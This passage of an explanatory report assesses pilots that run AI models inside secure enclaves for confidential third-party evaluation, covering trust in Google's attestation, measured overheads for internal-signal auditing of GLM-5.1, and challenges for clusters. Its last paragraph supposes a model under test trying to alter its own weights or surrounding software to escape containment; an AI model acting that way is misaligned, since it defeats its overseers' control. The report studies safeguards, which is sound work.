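The operating system inside the enclave was another weak point. Google publishes the system's source code and the measurements that users should expect, and outsiders have validated the build process. But nobody outside Google can rebuild a particular version and get the same measurement, because the process uses Google's private signing keys. An evaluator therefore has to trust that the published measurement comes from the published code.

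The attestation also depended on Google, whose services signed and verified the chip's report in the pilots. In the design, each participant checks the report independently, so that nobody has to trust a central service.

Google was therefore the model's owner, the host and the verifier. A dishonest Google could in principle have vouched for a false report without involving Intel or NVIDIA, which weakens the usual argument for enclaves, that a host can't cheat without the chip maker's help. Google also had physical access to the server, which would have been enough for some of the recent attacks on enclaves. The 2024 trial was better in this respect, even though it involved nothing secret. Microsoft hosted the enclave, and Microsoft and NVIDIA checked it, so neither the model's owner nor the evaluator was vouching for the machine.

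Isaac and colleagues say the method can "cryptographically verify" that both the model and the questions stay private. That is a fair description of the design but too strong for the pilots, because the evaluators still relied on Google for part of the code and for the attestation. The enclave probably made an accidental leak much less likely than in an ordinary API test, because the questions did not pass through the systems that normally log Google's API traffic. The pilots offer much less assurance against Google deliberately reading the questions.

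AVERI could have reduced its dependence on Google by checking the chip makers' signatures itself or by having another organisation do so. Moving the test to a different company's cloud would have helped more, but Google would then have had to send its weights to a competitor's data centre.

### What the pilots did not report

The technical report gives no scores, so readers can't learn from it how safely Gemini answered. It also omits the number of questions and the length of the tests, and it describes no attempt to attack the enclave or recover the questions afterward. The pilots show that several organisations could agree on such a test and carry it out, but they provide little evidence about how well the protection would hold up against someone trying to defeat it.

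The report also puts the enclave's overhead at less than 5%, a figure that comes from an NVIDIA blog post and that Trask and colleagues did not measure in the pilots. The 2024 write-up relied on a similar figure without testing it. The under-5% figure may well be roughly right for a small model on one chip, but the evidence for that comes from other experiments.

Trask and colleagues argue that computing speed is no longer the main obstacle, and that legal agreements and code review now take most of the effort. This is plausible, but their only timing is from the 2024 call, when both sides were reviewing public material. A record of the staff hours spent on the 2026 pilots would be much more useful to other evaluators deciding whether they could do the same.

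The people who reported the results also had an interest in them. Google tested its own model on its own cloud, and OpenMined, whose software ran the tests, lists Google among its early funders. They still disclosed all three gaps in their report.

### Looking inside a large model

The pilots examined only what the model wrote. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports broad agreement among researchers that outsiders can examine a model more thoroughly with deeper access, and that secure facilities could make such access possible. It also notes a gap between possible and existing facilities.

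Pour Demain, the Brussels think tank, has tested the technology for deeper access. Its design would let an auditor:

- record a model's internal signals
- change those signals to see how the model's behaviour changes
- follow which parts of the model handle each token
- measure how strongly each part of the input influences the answer

Controls at the exit would restrict and monitor the data the auditor takes away.

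The trial ran GLM-5.1, an openly available model, on eight NVIDIA H200 graphics processors. This was already an advance, because Schnabl and colleagues had written in 2025 that enclaves did not support several graphics processors at once. Pour Demain recorded the internal signals with vllm-lens, an open-source tool from the UK institute.

McCann-Sayles and Verma report that protection added 33–38% to the running time with this tool attached. The range seems to combine two models. Their table gives 33.4% for GLM-5.1, while the 38.3% belongs to a set of timings for which they name no model:

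| Set-up | Time without protection | Time with protection | Increase | Increase for GLM-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary use, with commands bundled | 0.445 s | 0.494 s | 11.1% | 6.7% |
| Commands sent one at a time, no tool | 1.589 s | 2.114 s | 33.1% | Not given |
| Commands sent one at a time, with vllm-lens | 1.567 s | 2.168 s | 38.3% | 33.4% |

The middle row shows that most of the increase comes from the software sending its commands one at a time. Asad and Grunseid also found that protection adds much more overhead in this case. In ordinary use, the software records the hundreds of commands needed for a token once and then replays them all with a single command. But the tool attaches small programs to the model's layers to copy out their signals, and a replayed recording skips those programs. The software therefore has to turn off the recording and send every command separately.

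Even without the tool, sending the commands one at a time raised the overhead of protection from 11.1% to 33.1%. Attaching the tool added only about five more percentage points.

These percentages compare each set-up with the same set-up outside an enclave, so they leave out the slowdown from the tool itself. Outside an enclave, the model took 3.5 times as long with the tool as in ordinary use. With both the tool and the enclave, it took almost five times as long. An auditor planning a long investigation would have to allow for the larger figure, although the enclave causes only a small part of the slowdown.

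Much of the delay may be avoidable. McCann-Sayles and Verma suggest that the software could send separate commands only for the layers under examination and replay the rest from a recording. Nobody had built this version when they wrote. They consider the existing speed good enough for an audit, which seems reasonable because an auditor examines far fewer answers than a commercial service produces.

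The trial provides more evidence about speed than about secrecy, because anyone can already download GLM-5.1. A company with a private model would want to know how much of it an auditor could reconstruct from the recorded signals, and timings don't measure that. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, which proposes a similar design, calls the underlying enclave technology, though not the measuring tools, ready for production. It describes three ways to set up such a facility, each spreading trust differently among the participants, so that more model owners might be willing to take part.

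### How the trials compare

The four projects tested different parts of the problem. None of them combined real secrets, deep access and a very large model.

| Trial | Secrets protected | What the evaluator could examine | Model | Who had to be trusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenMined, Anthropic and the UK institute, 2024 | None; public model and questions | Answers and the model's structure | GPT-2 | AMD, NVIDIA and Microsoft |
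| *Attestable Audits*, 2025 | None; public model and questions | Overall scores | Llama 3.1, 8 billion weights | Amazon, as chip designer and host |
| Google DeepMind and partners, 2026 | Google's weights and the evaluators' questions | Full answers | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, small enough for one H100 | Google, Intel and NVIDIA |
| Pour Demain, 2026 | None; public model | Internal signals | GLM-5.1, about 744 billion weights | The chip makers and the enclave platform |

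An evaluator who wants to test a commercial model with private questions can learn most from the Google pilots, because they involved a company's real code and its lawyers. Pour Demain's trial is better evidence on whether an enclave can run a model of roughly the size evaluators care about most. Together, the two results don't show that double-blind testing of a leading model is now routine. A large private model would probably come with more proprietary code than Flash Lite, and its owner would have more to lose from a leak.

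### Models spread over many machines

The H100 in the Google pilots had 80 gigabytes of memory. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, would need at least 13 such chips just to hold the weights. Trask and colleagues expect leading models to need clusters of machines, and their next goal is to run a test on one.

Every machine in the cluster would need its own attestation, and the connections between machines would need encryption. The machines pass each other numbers calculated from the questions, so one unprotected machine could expose information about them even if the others were secure. Yin and Wang's findings on the B300 show that attestation can leave gaps even between the chips of a single system.

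Encryption also doesn't hide when machines communicate or how much they send. The 2024 report by Trask and colleagues warns that these patterns could reveal proprietary information about the model, and that the risk grows with the size of the cluster. The risk is mainly to the model's owner, because the patterns depend on how the owner has divided the model among the machines. The report lists the problem as a subject for research and offers no solution.

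The owner may also want to hide the model's structure from the evaluator. Trask and colleagues plan to use *deferred execution*, in which the evaluator specifies operations and the system later runs them on the real model without revealing how it is built. This would be especially useful for examining internal signals, because the evaluator normally has to know which layer to look at.

A large test might occupy an expensive cluster for days, so the two sides would have to agree on who pays and how to follow its progress. If a machine failed halfway through, they would also need a way to restart the test without letting either side's engineers look inside.

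Trask and colleagues speculate that enclaves could one day help contain a model during tests of its hacking skills. If the model tried to alter its weights or the software around it, the enclave's measurements would no longer match and the test would stop. But an enclave usually takes its measurements as the software loads, so it would have to keep checking its software throughout the test to catch such a change.
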